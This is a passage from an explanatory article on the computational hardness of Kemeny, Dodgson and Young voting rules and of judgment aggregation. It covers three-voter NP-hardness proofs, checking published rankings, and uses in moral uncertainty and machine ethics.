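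Both ℓ and r can go to either endpoint, because their arrows change direction halfway between the endpoints. ℓ beats every block from the first endpoint to the midpoint and loses to every block from the midpoint to the second endpoint. Moving ℓ from one endpoint to the other therefore gains as much as it loses. The table gives the lowest cost of placing ℓ and r among an endpoint's blocks, in multiples of M.

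| The edge's endpoints | Cost of ℓ | Cost of r | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the left group | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| One in each group | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both in the right group | 1 | 1 | 2 |

So each cut edge saves M. The other costs are the same for every division of the points, apart from the arrows between the edge options themselves, which together cost less than M. If n is the number of points, d is the distance between the numbers of an edge's two endpoints, and c is the number of cut edges, the cheapest ranking for a given division goes against arrows with a total margin of

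3nM² + Σ (6d + 3)M − cM + (less than M),

where the sum runs over all edges. A ranking within a suitable budget exists exactly when some division cuts at least k edges, so anyone who could find Kemeny rankings quickly could also solve MAX CUT quickly.

The remaining step is to find three voters whose votes produce all these arrows. For an edge between points i and j, with i before j, they vote as follows.

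| Voter | Order of the points | Order of the blocks | Position of ℓ and r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First to last | A, E, F, B, C, D | At i: A, ℓ, E, F, B, r, C, D |
| 2 | Last to first | B, D, F, A, C, E | At the midpoint: B, D, F, then ℓ and r, then A, C, E |
| 3 | First to last | C, D, E, A, B, F | At j: C, D, r, E, A, B, ℓ, F |

Two of the three voters list the points from first to last, which gives the arrows between points. Within a point, two voters prefer A to B, two prefer D to A, and so on for all 15 pairs of letters. The edge options work because pairs of voters cancel each other out. At point i, voter 2 places ℓ and r above all six blocks and voter 3 places them below, so voter 1 determines the arrows there. Voter 2 determines the arrows at the midpoint in the same way, and voter 3 determines those at point j.

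Every pair of options in this election splits the voters two to one. Adding pairs of voters with opposite rankings extends the result to every larger odd number of voters. Together with the theorem for even numbers of voters, this means finding a Kemeny ranking is easy for one or two voters and NP-hard for every larger fixed number.

### Who found the proof

OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the reduction in July 2026, after working on its own for about six and three-quarter hours. Peters had for some time been asking language models for a proof for five voters, with little success. Peters gave this model the papers on Conitzer's tournaments and the seven-voter result, and warned it not to try to build the same tournaments from five rankings. Its five-voter proof was complicated and needed 26 options where the final version has six blocks.

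Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then made little progress on the three-voter case but left notes and scripts. GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra used these and the five-voter proof to find a reduction for three voters in roughly four hours. Peters simplified the reduction with the help of both models and wrote the paper. He also formalised the proof with Claude models in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

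Madarasi had nearly finished a separate proof, given in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026), when Peters's appeared. Both proofs start from MAX CUT and give each point six blocks with exactly two best orders, but Madarasi's uses one extra option per edge and Peters's uses two. In Madarasi's networks, every point has four edges. If X is the group of points on one side of the cut, the number of cut edges is therefore four times the number of points in X, minus twice the number of edges with both ends in X. Madarasi makes one block slightly larger than the others, so each point in X lowers the total disagreement by 2M and each edge with both ends in X raises it by M. Each cut edge therefore lowers the total by M/2, apart from small errors.

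Both proofs construct elections with an enormous number of options. The smallest network that fits Madarasi's construction has five points, all joined to one another. Its best division cuts six edges and is easy to find by hand, but the corresponding election has 61,460 options. Peters's construction turns a triangle into an election with about 14 billion options. Smaller constructions may well exist, but these are no evidence that a vote on 20 options is difficult.

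### When broad agreement makes the ranking easy

Cycles cannot occur if a large enough majority of voters agrees on the order of every pair of options. Madarasi shows that the Kemeny ranking is easy to find when this majority is more than two thirds for every pair, and that the problem is NP-hard at two thirds or below.

The easy half has a short proof. Suppose that x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each with the support of more than two thirds of the voters. The three majorities then add up to more than twice the number of voters. But no ranking can place x above y, y above z and z above x, so each voter belongs to at most two of the majorities, and the total is at most twice the number of voters. This contradiction rules out cycles of three options, which also rules out longer cycles because one option in every pair beats the other. The Kemeny ranking then places each option above those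 it beats.

The hard half uses the three-voter theorem, because every majority in those elections is exactly two thirds. The problem can also be hard for larger electorates with majorities close to two thirds. With 100 voters, majorities of at least 67 on every pair of candidates guarantee an easy problem, but majorities of 66 do not. A hard case with 66 has 32 copies of each ranking from a hard three-voter election, plus two pairs of voters, each pair with opposite rankings. On every pair of candidates, 64 + 2 = 66 of the 100 voters are then on the winning side.

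The condition has to hold for every pair. In the Hiring Decision, two of the majorities are 70%, but the third is only 60%, and there is a cycle. A cycle is possible when any majority is below two-thirds, but many such votes have none.

### Three moral theories

An agent with equal credence in three moral theories has three voters of equal weight, which is the case that Peters and Madarasi proved hard. Considering only a few theories therefore doesn't make a Kemeny ranking easy to find. The two-thirds guarantee doesn't help either, because more than two thirds of three equal voters means all three, and if the theories agree on every pair of options, there is nothing to aggregate. The ranking is easier to find when there are only a few options.

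The three rankings in the hard elections also disagree unusually often. Since every pair splits the voters two to one, two of the rankings disagree on two thirds of the pairs on average, while two random rankings disagree on about half. Moral theories tend to agree much more than this. A utilitarian, a Kantian and a care ethicist would all rank visiting a sick friend above robbing one. But high agreement does not guarantee an easy problem. If a hard election also included thousands of terrible acts that all three theories ranked last, in the same order, the theories would agree on nearly every pair, but ranking the original acts would be as hard as before.

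Replacing Kemeny's rule with another kind of compromise may not make the problem easier. One alternative minimises the ranking's greatest distance from any voter, so that no theory fares too badly. Madarasi proves that this is also NP-hard for three voters. Another minimises the sum of the squared distances, a kind of mean that Kemeny also considered. Peters points out that an existing hardness proof for four voters can be adapted to three.

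Unequal credences can make the problem trivial. If one theory has more than half the credence, it decides every pairwise vote, so its ranking is the Kemeny ranking. An agent that is 51% confident in utilitarianism needs to compute only the utilitarian ranking, but it then makes no compromise with the other theories.

If each of three theories has less than half the credence, any two of them outvote the third, and the arrows point the same way as they would with equal credences. But the margins differ. With credences of 40%, 35% and 25%, as in the charity example, the penalty for going against a two-to-one majority is 20 if utilitarianism is in the minority, 30 if the Kantian theory is, and 50 if the ethics of care is. Both hardness proofs for three voters rely on all the margins being equal, so they do not establish whether the problem is also hard for credences like these.

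## Why is it harder still to name or check the winner?

The three-voter theorem concerns whether some ranking has a Kemeny cost of at most k, but voters usually want to know which option won or whether the announced result is right. A correct answer to either question can be harder to prove.

### Three questions about one vote

In Brandt's example with 29 voters, D wins under Dodgson's rule with a score of three swaps. It is easy to prove that three swaps are enough, because anyone given the list of swaps can make them and recount the majorities. To prove that D wins, one must also show that every rival needs at least three swaps, which requires checking every way of making two swaps. That is a few thousand cases here, but the number grows very quickly with the score. Proving that an option does not win also has two parts, since one must show that a rival needs only a certain number of swaps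 and that the option needs more.

The table compares three claims about a Kemeny vote.

| Claim | Short proof if true | Short proof if false | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some ranking costs at most k | That ranking | None expected | NP-complete |
| Option x wins | None expected | None expected | Complete for parallel access to NP |
| This ranking has the lowest cost | None expected | A cheaper ranking | coNP-complete |

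"None expected" assumes that NP and coNP are different classes. Most computer scientists believe this, but it is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because NP could equal coNP even if P does not equal NP.

### Finding a Dodgson winner with one batch of questions

Suppose a machine could answer any NP question instantly. In the 29-voter example, no option needs more than 87 swaps, because moving it to the top of every ballot takes at most three swaps per voter. So for each option we ask whether its Dodgson score is at most 0, at most 1, and so on up to 86. For D, the answer is no for 0, 1 and 2 and yes from 3 onwards, so its score is 3. Four options make 348 questions. No question depends on the answer to another, so we can send all 348 to the machine in one batch and then just compare the four scores.

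With n voters and m options, the batch has m × n × (m − 1) questions, which is polynomial in n and m. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (1997), in *Exact Analysis of Dodgson Elections*, use this argument to show that parallel access to NP is enough to name a Dodgson winner. The same argument works for Young's rule, with questions about how many voters an option can keep.

To check whether x wins under Kemeny's rule, Madarasi uses two lists of yes-or-no questions. The first list covers whether any ranking has a total disagreement with the voters of at most t, for every possible t. The second list is the same but considers only rankings with x in first place. If the lowest total disagreement is the same for both lists, x is a winner. With three voters and 20 options, 1,140 questions are enough.

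Far fewer questions are also enough if we can ask them one after another. In the Dodgson example, we first find how many of the 348 answers are yes. "Are at least 174 of them yes?" is itself an NP question, because evidence for 174 yes-answers proves it. By halving the range each time, nine such questions give the exact total. The tenth asks whether there is evidence for that many yes-answers that would make D the winner if all the other answers were no. Since the total is exact, the other answers must be no. Naming a winner therefore takes little extra work once we can answer NP questions, but we lose the short proof.

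### Why one NP question is not enough

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that naming a Dodgson winner is NP-hard, but they did not know whether the problem was in NP. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe proved that it is complete for the class known as parallel access to NP, meaning that it belongs to the class and every problem in the class reduces to it. The class contains coNP, because a computer can ask one NP question and reverse the answer. So if naming a Dodgson winner were in NP, NP would equal coNP.

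The proof uses elections in which the Dodgson score encodes the answer to an NP-complete problem. The problem can be pictured as a hospital with q surgeons, q nurses and q operating rooms, and a list of possible teams, each consisting of one surgeon, one nurse and one room. The question is whether the hospital can choose q teams that use every person and room exactly once. In the corresponding election, an option c is one vote short against each of 3q rivals, which stand for the surgeons, nurses and rooms. Each team has a voter who ranks the team's three members just above c, then a spare option, then all the other rivals.

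Each swap moves c past only one option, so c needs at least 3q swaps. If the hospital can choose suitable teams, 3q swaps are enough, because c can climb three places on each chosen team's ballot. Otherwise, one swap is wasted moving c past a spare option, so c's score is 3q + 1.

The next step combines several such elections into one by adding their scores. Another construction merges two elections so that the scores of c and d each rise by one, while every other option does worse than c. The winner then depends on which of two totals is smaller.

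An earlier theorem by Klaus Wagner shows why comparing two totals is so hard. It concerns lists of NP questions in which all the yes-answers come before all the no-answers. If a problem can encode whether the number of yes-answers in any such list is odd, it is at least as hard as every problem in parallel access to NP. The Dodgson construction puts the odd-numbered questions into one total and the even-numbered questions into the other. If the number of yes-answers is even, each odd-numbered question has the same answer as the question after it. If the number is odd, exactly one of these pairs disagrees, which changes the difference between the totals by one.

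Rothe, Spakowski and Vogel (2001), in *Exact Complexity of the Winner Problem for Young Elections*, proved the same result for Young's rule. Their reduction compares two collections of sets. Option c has a Young score of 2κ + 1, where κ is the largest number of sets that can be chosen from the first collection without any overlap, and d's score depends on the second collection in the same way. To keep other options from winning, they replace each one with as many copies as there are voters and rotate the order of the copies from ballot to ballot. Every copy then ranks below the copy before it on all ballots but one, so it cannot beat that copy if more than one voter remains.

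Hemaspaandra, Spakowski and Vogel (2006), in *The complexity of Kemeny elections*, completed the set with Kemeny's rule.

### Three voters are enough under Kemeny's rule

Madarasi shows that naming a Kemeny winner is complete for parallel access to NP even with three voters. The proof starts from the question of whether a network G has a larger independent set than a network H. An independent set is a group of points with no edge between any two of them.

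Madarasi first joins the networks into one. Half A contains two copies of G and one extra point. Half B contains two copies of H and two extra points, one of which is v. The extra points have no edges within their own half. Every point in A has an edge to every point in B, so an independent set must lie entirely in one half. If the largest independent sets in G and H have g and h points, the largest in A has 2g + 1 and the largest in B has 2h + 2. These sizes can't be equal, because one is odd and the other is even. If g is greater than h, every largest set lies in A and leaves v out. Otherwise, every largest set lies in B and includes v.

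As in the election for MAX CUT, each point has two best orders of its blocks, which here mean "in the set" and "out of the set". Putting a point in the set lowers the ranking's cost by about 2M, where M is again a very large number, and each edge with both ends in the set raises it by about 3M. Removing one end of such an edge therefore always lowers the cost, so the best rankings correspond to the largest independent sets. Madarasi then adds a few options, including c, which belongs at the top of the ranking if v is out of the set and lower down if v is in. So c wins exactly when G has the larger independent set.

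The same construction shows that it is just as hard to decide whether c ranks above another given option in every Kemeny ranking, or in at least one.

### When Dodgson's and Young's rules become easy

With three voters, the Dodgson and Young winners are easy to find. Young's rule requires trying only eight groups of voters. Under Dodgson's rule, an option benefits only from moving up a ballot. With 100 options, it can end up in at most 100 places on each of the three ballots, which gives at most a million combinations to check for each option. An agent with equal credence in three moral theories therefore faces a hard problem only under Kemeny's rule.

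Moral theories also differ from people in that an agent can divide its credence in a theory as finely as it likes. Fishburn's version of Dodgson's rule in effect allows such divisions, because its winner stays the same when every voter is copied. To score an option x, the agent chooses how much of its credence in each theory to shift to a ballot with x one place higher, two places higher, and so on. It minimises the total movement needed for x to have at least half the credence against every rival. This is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. The ordinary Dodgson score is hard to compute because the shifts must come in whole voters. Rothe and colleagues proved that Fishburn's version is easy to compute, and Young had already found a similar method for a divisible version of his own rule. In the Hiring Decision, C has to gain 10% of the credence and the other applicants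 20% each, so C still wins.

Treating voters as divisible doesn't make Kemeny's rule easier to compute. Copying every voter ten times multiplies each ranking's total disagreement with the voters by ten, so the best ranking stays the same. Koutecký, Melissinos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continuous Computational Social Choice* that determining the Kemeny winner is therefore still complete for parallel access to NP when a continuous population replaces individual voters.

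Naming a winner can be easier than calculating a score. Some moral theories may only divide acts into permissible and impermissible ones. If every voter sorts the options into two groups like this, the option with the most approvals beats or ties every other option. Young's own version of the rule counts ties as victories, so this option wins without removing any voters. But Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2018), in *Election Score Can Be Harder Than Winner*, prove that calculating the Young score of an arbitrary option is still NP-complete in this case. If ties do not count as victories, naming the winner is as hard as before.

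### Checking a published ranking

*Kemeny Consensus Complexity* (Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, 2021) proves that checking whether a given ranking has the lowest Kemeny cost is coNP-complete. Madarasi extends the result to three voters, and also to checking whether a ranking is the only one with the lowest cost.

Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra start from another network problem. A cover is a set of points that includes at least one end of every edge, and it is coNP-complete to decide whether a given cover is as small as possible. Richard Karp's 1972 construction turns each point p into an arrow p → p′, and each edge between p and q into two arrows, p′ → q and q′ → p. Each edge then produces a cycle, p → p′ → q → q′ → p, and reversing either p → p′ or q → q′ breaks it. The smallest cover corresponds to the fewest arrows that must be reversed to break all the cycles. McGarvey's method, with two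 voters per arrow, then turns the arrows into an election.

A small example shows how a ranking can look right and be wrong. Take three points in a row, with edges from a to b and from b to c. The set {a, c} is a cover, and it stops being one if we remove either point, but {b} is smaller. The network becomes seven arrows, and so an election with six options and 14 voters. The two covers correspond to these rankings:

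| Cover | Ranking | Kemeny cost |
|---|---|---|
| {a, c} | a′, c′, b, b′, a, c | 102 |
| {b} | b′, a, c, a′, c′, b | 100 |

If the official publishes the first ranking, a critic can't improve it by moving one option at a time, because any better ranking has to reverse the order of a and a′, of b and b′, and of c and c′ all at once. But once somebody produces the second ranking, anyone can add up its score and see that the official was wrong.

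Equally short proofs that a ranking *is* the best probably don't always exist. A proof that a ranking with a Kemeny score of 100 is the best would also show that no ranking has a score of 99 or less. Deciding whether claims of this second kind are true is coNP-complete, so if every true one had a short proof, NP would equal coNP.

### What a losing stakeholder can check

Suppose a regional authority uses Kemeny's rule to rank 40 flood-defence projects and funds them from the top until the money runs out. One town's project narrowly misses funding. If the authority has published the ballots, the town can count the pairwise disagreements between them and the official ranking, but it can't tell from this count whether another ranking would have fewer. Under the Borda rule, the town could check the whole result by adding up each project's scores.

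The town could itself search for a ranking with a lower Kemeny score, but in general that is as hard as the authority's own task. *On weakly and strongly popular rankings* (2021) explains that anyone with a fast method for finding a lower-scoring ranking whenever one exists could start with any ranking and apply the method repeatedly. Each step would lower the score by at least one, so the process would soon reach a Kemeny ranking.

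Even a correct ranking may not settle the complaint, because several rankings may be equally good. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra give an example with three voters, who rank four options a > b > c > d, c > a > d > b, and b > c > d > a. Three rankings tie for the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters, at 6, and each has a different option at the top. If the authority publishes only one of them, supporters of the other two can legitimately ask how it broke the tie.

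The difficulty of checking the winner does not prevent strategic voting either. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra show that voters who want a particular ranking to win can do no better than to submit that ranking as their vote, so they know how to vote even though they may be unable to tell whether it will succeed.

The authority can make its decision easier to challenge by publishing the full ranking. If that ranking is not the best one, a short disproof always exists, which is not guaranteed when the authority publishes only the winner. Under Dodgson's rule, the authority could publish the swaps that make the winning option beat all others, and a critic could refute the result by finding a shorter list for a rival.

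Many results also have short proofs, though no general method produces them. In the six-option example, the minorities on each pair contribute 98 to the cost of every ranking. The arrows a → a′ → b → b′ → a form a cycle, so every ranking also goes against at least one of them, which adds at least 2. Every ranking therefore costs at least 100, and the second ranking costs exactly 100.

When cycles overlap, linear programming can find the best bound of this kind. If the bound is too low, a solver can split the rankings into those with x above y and those with y above x, consider each group separately, and keep splitting until it has ruled out any ranking with less total disagreement. According to a forum post, *Kemeny Condorcet method, NP-complete to determine winner*, Conitzer, Davenport and Kalagnanam used linear programming bounds in 2006 to shorten such searches. A full record of the search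 is a certificate that the ranking is optimal, but it may be very long because each split can double the number of cases.

A long certificate can still be useful, because a computer can check it. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis Levent Alpöge obtained with Anthropic's models has 17.4 million lines of Lean code. The town would need a trustworthy checking program and somebody to run it, which takes more work than a Borda count but far less than solving the problem again.

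The town has a stronger complaint if the authority calls its ranking optimal without having a certificate. Without one, the authority should say that this is the best ranking it has found, and publish the ranking's cost with a lower bound. If these are 1,040 and 1,020, the town knows that no ranking could lower the cost by more than 20. It still doesn't know whether its project would get funding under a better ranking.

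## Is it any easier to combine yes-or-no judgments?

A ranking shows which option a voter prefers but not why. Voters can instead answer yes or no to the questions on which a decision depends. Judgment aggregation studies how to combine these answers when the questions are logically connected. Combining them is easy when there are few questions, but in general it is at least as hard as finding a Kemeny ranking, because rankings are a special case of such answers.

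### Consistent voters, inconsistent majority

Suppose a care robot looks after a woman with dementia, who asks where her husband is. He died years ago, and the robot could reply that he is out. Her daughter, her nurse and her doctor agree that this reply is forbidden if and only if it deceives her and deceiving her is forbidden. The nurse thinks deception is acceptable here because the truth would only cause fresh grief. The doctor thinks deceiving a patient is always forbidden, but that a soothing phrase like this is not deception.

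| Voter | The reply deceives her | Deceiving her is forbidden | The reply is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nurse | Yes | No | No |
| Doctor | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three voters is consistent, but the majority view is that the reply meets both conditions for being forbidden and yet is allowed. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2014), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, credit this pattern to Kornhauser and Sager, who in 1993 described three judges voting on whether there was a binding contract, whether the defendant broke it, and whether she was therefore guilty.

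A different threshold for acceptance would not help. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that, when statements are connected in ways like this, no procedure can treat all voters alike, treat all statements alike, decide each statement only from who accepts it, and always give a complete and consistent result. In the example, "the reply deceives her", "deceiving her is forbidden" and "the reply is allowed" are each accepted by two voters, so such a procedure has to give all three the same verdict. Accepting all three is contradictory, and rejecting all three means that the reply is forbidden even though it does not deceive her and deceiving her is allowed.

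### Three ways to repair the majority view

With only three voters, some of the repairs produce ties, so suppose the care provider asks 100 people. Thirty agree with the daughter, 36 with the nurse and 34 with the doctor. The majority views are the same as before. Sixty-six people think the reply deceives her, 64 think deceiving her is forbidden, and 70 think the reply is allowed.

The distance-based rule is Kemeny's rule applied to judgments. It selects the consistent set of judgments J that minimises

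Σᵢ H(J, Jᵢ),

where Jᵢ is the set of judgments of voter i and H, the Hamming distance, is the number of statements on which two sets differ. Only four sets are consistent.

| Consistent set of judgments | Disagreements with the 100 voters | Majority judgments overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Deceives; deceiving forbidden; reply forbidden | 140 | 1 |
| Deceives; deceiving acceptable; reply allowed | 128 | 1 |
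| Does not deceive; deceiving forbidden; reply allowed | 132 | 1 |
| Does not deceive; deceiving acceptable; reply allowed | 160 | 2 |

The distance-based rule selects the nurse's view, with 128 disagreements. It overrides the majority judgment with the least support, much as Kemeny's rule breaks a single cycle at its weakest arrow. With only the original three voters, the daughter's, nurse's and doctor's views would tie.

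A second rule keeps as many of the majority judgments as it can without contradiction, ignoring the sizes of the majorities. It is the counterpart of a voting rule named after Patrick Slater. Here it gives a three-way tie, because dropping any one of the three majority judgments leaves the other two consistent. One of the tied outcomes forbids the reply and two allow it, so the robot would still need a way to break the tie.

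The premise-based procedure takes majority votes only on the premises, which here are whether the reply deceives her and whether deceiving her is forbidden, and derives the conclusion from the results. Both premises get a majority, so the conclusion is that the reply is forbidden, although 70 of the 100 voters think it is allowed.

The direction of this difference is predictable. If an act is forbidden only when several conditions all hold, anyone who thinks it forbidden accepts every condition, so a majority for forbidding it is also a majority for each condition. The premise-based procedure therefore forbids every act that a direct vote would forbid, and sometimes others. When any one of several grounds is enough to forbid an act, the procedure can instead allow acts that a direct vote would forbid, but not the reverse. Endriss, Grandi and Porello give an example with this structure. Suppose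 three people all think an act is wrong, one because it deceives, one because it invades privacy and one because it wastes money. Each ground loses by two votes to one, so the procedure allows an act that everybody thinks is wrong. The distance-based rule would keep the unanimous verdict, with a three-way tie over the reason.

Somebody also has to decide which statements are the premises. This is one of the moral choices that Baum and Slavkovik argue voting does not remove. A direct vote on the conclusion avoids this decision but gives the robot a verdict without reasons, which is little help with the next case.

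### Why consistency is hard to check

Endriss, Grandi and Porello prove that the premise-based procedure runs in polynomial time if the premises are the basic statements from which all the others are built. The procedure then only has to count the votes on each premise and check which conclusions follow from the accepted premises. If the premises constrain one another, a majority vote on them can be inconsistent too.

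The other two repairs have to search among consistent sets of judgments, and even checking whether a set is consistent can be hard. Deciding whether a list of statements can all be true together is the satisfiability problem, of which 3-SAT is a special case. Lang and Slavkovik, in *How Hard is it to Compute Majority-Preserving Judgment Aggregation Rules?*, give a construction showing that this doesn't get easier just because each voter submits a consistent set.

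A 3-SAT problem with ten conditions can be turned into a vote among 20 people, two for each condition. For each condition φ, all 20 judge three statements: x, y, and "if x and y, then φ", where x and y are different for each condition. The two voters assigned to φ accept all three statements, which commits them to φ. The other 18 accept "if x and y, then φ", but nine of them reject x and the other nine reject y, so none of them is committed to φ. Each voter is therefore committed to only one condition, which is easy to satisfy. But x and y each get 11 of the 20 votes, so the majority accepts all 30 statements and is committed to all ten conditions. Finding out whether the majority view is consistent means solving the original 3-SAT problem.

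The same election shows why the largest consistent part of the majority view is hard to find. For each condition, one can either keep all three statements and so accept φ, or drop one and avoid accepting φ. The largest consistent part has 20 + k statements, where k is the largest number of conditions that can hold together. Lang and Slavkovik prove that deciding whether a given judgment belongs to every best outcome is complete for parallel access to NP, the class that also contains the problem of naming a Kemeny winner.

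### Rankings as a special case

A ranking is a set of yes-or-no judgments, one for each pair of options, such as "malaria nets are better than prison reform". These judgments must be transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. In a majority cycle, the majority's judgments violate this condition. The Kendall tau distance between two rankings is the number of judgments on which they differ, so the distance-based rule applied to these judgments is Kemeny's rule.

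Endriss, Grandi and Porello use this connection to prove that the distance-based rule is complete for parallel access to NP. The theorems of Peters and Madarasi also carry over, so combining yes-or-no judgments under this rule can be hard even with only three voters.

The number of statements matters more. Twenty statements allow at most 1,048,576 combinations of answers, which a computer can check in a moment. But comparing twenty options in pairs takes 190 statements, which allow too many combinations to check this way. A committee with three or four questions about each act, like the family in the example, faces an easy problem as long as it treats the acts separately.

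Some rules that are easy for rankings become hard for general judgments. Ranked pairs, one of the polynomial-time alternatives to Dodgson's rule, accepts majorities from largest to smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted. The judgment version accepts statements in order of support and skips any that contradict those already accepted. Checking for a cycle is quick, but checking for a contradiction is an NP question, and each check depends on the results of the previous ones, so they can't all be run at once. Endriss and de Haan (2015), in *Complexity of the Winner Determination Problem in Judgment Aggregation*, prove that this rule is in a higher class than the judgment versions of Kemeny's, Slater's and Young's rules, even when the order for breaking ties is fixed in advance. The ranking version of ranked pairs is in a lower class than the ranking versions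 of all three.

The Borda rule also loses its advantage. Its closest counterpart scores a statement by how many judgments each voter would have to reverse before rejecting it. When the logical links between statements are complicated, even this number is hard to compute. *The Complexity Landscape of Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, de Haan and colleagues, 2020) classifies eleven rules that work for any set of statements and always give consistent results. Six, including the versions of the Kemeny, Dodgson, Young and Borda rules, are complete for parallel access to NP. The other five are in classes that are probably harder.

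An easy method is to choose one voter's whole set of judgments, such as the set with the fewest disagreements with everyone else's. The result is consistent because that voter's judgments were, and the search covers only the sets that voters submitted. In the example with 100 people, this method also gives the nurse's view. However, the group can never adopt a compromise that no voter proposed.

### Which moral rules keep the problem easy?

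In these results, the statements can be logically connected in any way. In *Hunting for Tractable Languages for Judgment Aggregation* (2018), de Haan argues that this makes judgment aggregation look harder than it often is, and examines simpler kinds of connection.

The easiest case is when every condition links at most two statements, as in "if an act is torture, it is forbidden". Majority voting is then always consistent. Any contradiction would include two incompatible judgments, each held by a majority. Two majorities always share at least one voter, and that voter would have contradicted herself. Three majorities need not have a voter in common, which is how the contradiction arises in the robot example. The majority there violates a condition that links three statements: if the reply deceives her *and* deceiving her is forbidden, then the reply is forbidden.

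So a code of absolute prohibitions is safe, but one whose prohibitions depend on circumstances may not be. De Haan proves that the distance-based rule and the largest-consistent-part rule stay complete for parallel access to NP even if every condition has the form "if all of these hold, then so does this", as many moral and legal rules do. However, contradictions between such conditions are easy to detect, so the rule that accepts statements in order of support is easy to compute if the tie-breaking order is fixed.

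De Haan's other approach is to rewrite the conditions before anybody votes. The new form is a network of "and" and "or" in which the parts joined by "and" never share a statement. The robot example becomes two alternatives:

- the reply is forbidden, it deceives her, and deceiving her is forbidden; or
- the reply is allowed, and either it does not deceive her (whatever one thinks of deceiving her) or it deceives her and deceiving her is acceptable.

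We can apply the distance-based rule by giving each judgment a score equal to the number of voters who share it, adding the scores at every "and", and taking the higher total at every "or". The first alternative scores 30 + 66 + 64 = 160. The second scores 70 plus the higher of 34 + 64 and 66 + 36, for a total of 172. The nurse's view wins with 172 agreements out of 300, leaving the same 128 disagreements as before.

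The rewriting can take exponential time or produce an enormous network, but it happens only once. This would suit a machine that applies the same moral rules to thousands of decisions, because its designers could do the slow part before deployment. De Haan also shows that the rewriting is manageable when the links between statements are nearly tree-like. Even after the rewriting, Young's rule stays hard, and so does the rule that minimises the greatest distance from any one voter. The second of these is hard even when the statements have no logical links.

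Lang and Slavkovik add that several of the rules, including the distance-based one, are easy to compute when the statements can contradict one another in only a few ways. They expect this to be true of many real sets of questions.

### Numbers, necessity and possibility

Asking for numbers instead of yes-or-no answers does not remove the inconsistency. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) describes three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's total is the product of the other two figures. But the median estimates are €106,000 per worker, 26 million workers and a total of €2,900 billion, while the first two multiply to €2,756 billion. Averages fail in the same way. A panel that estimated the probability of a harm, its severity and the expected harm would face the same problem. Dietrich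 and List mention combining the inputs of several AI agents as an application. They conclude that the median performs reasonably well overall, though not perfectly.

In *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, Nagai and Ono (2026) study statements built from a single fact by repeatedly adding "necessarily" or "possibly". For certain arrangements of possible worlds, they prove that any procedure that respects unanimous judgments and treats acceptance and rejection symmetrically lets one voter dictate every outcome. Aggregation can still be computationally easy, because the same analysis reduces the consistency check to a small combinatorial problem. Procedures that give up the symmetry, and have no dictator, can therefore run efficiently.

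### What has been built for machine ethics?

Marija Slavkovik, who worked on several of these complexity results, also co-wrote *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018), which proposes an architecture for an autonomous system that has to answer to its manufacturer, its users and the law. The system looks for a moral agreement by formal argumentation, in which arguments can defeat one another, and it can use the same arguments to explain its behaviour. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) develops the idea further. This approach is related to judgment aggregation, but the outcome depends on which arguments survive rather than on how many voters accept a statement.

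General software for the hard rules came later than the theory. When de Haan and Slavkovik published *Answer Set Programming for Judgment Aggregation* in 2019, they knew of no implementation and thought computational difficulty was the likely reason. They showed how to translate the rules for an existing type of logic solver. In *Declarative Approaches to Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation* (2024), Conati, Niskanen and Järvisalo released open-source programs for nine rules, which handle much larger problems than the earlier method. They tested the programs on real preference data, not moral judgments.

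One system does use a solver to combine people's moral judgments. In *Are You the A-hole?*, Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026) applied it to 600 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model, GPT-5.1, read each comment and recorded whether it implied that the person caused harm, meant to, showed empathy and apologised. It also rated the quality of the comment's reasoning, and this rating determined the comment's weight, between 2 and 50. The solver Z3 then looked for the answers to these four questions that minimised the total weight of the judgments they contradicted. A fixed table turned the answers into a verdict. For example, intended harm means that the person was in the wrong.

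Munir and colleagues give the solver no logical conditions that connect the four questions, so the best answer to each is the one with more total weight, which takes only a few additions to find. The system is in effect a premise-based procedure with weighted votes, so it avoids the hard problem.

It also has that procedure's bias. Suppose three comments have equal weight, and one finds intended harm, one finds accidental harm, and one finds a bad intention that harmed nobody. Harm and intention each win by two to one, so the system decides the person was in the wrong, although only one comment supports that verdict under its own table.

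The system changed the forum's verdict in 372 of the 600 cases, mostly towards blaming the person who asked. Munir and colleagues attribute this shift to careful commenters noticing what the person left out, and to the system being less open to herd behaviour. Some of the shift may instead come from voting on the premises, which also favours blaming the asker. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, because the forum's official verdict is that of its most upvoted comment, whereas the system counts every comment and weights it by quality. Three reviewers assessed 50 of the disputes without seeing the forum's verdict or the solver's answers to the four questions, and they agreed with the system 86% of the time. This suggests that the system's verdicts are reasonable but does not show which part of the method makes them so.

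Other systems avoid logical links between judgments by collecting only one score from each model. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that combines several language models' scores for the same dilemma, giving more weight to the models it estimates to be more reliable. A single score cannot be logically inconsistent, but it does not record whether the models objected to the deception or to something else.

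## How large a vote can be solved exactly?

The proofs that the Kemeny, Dodgson and Young rules are hard to compute don't establish how long it takes to solve a vote on 20 or 200 options. An exponential-time method can still finish within a second on a vote of realistic size, and real votes often have structure that the elections in the hardness proofs lack.

### Subsets instead of rankings

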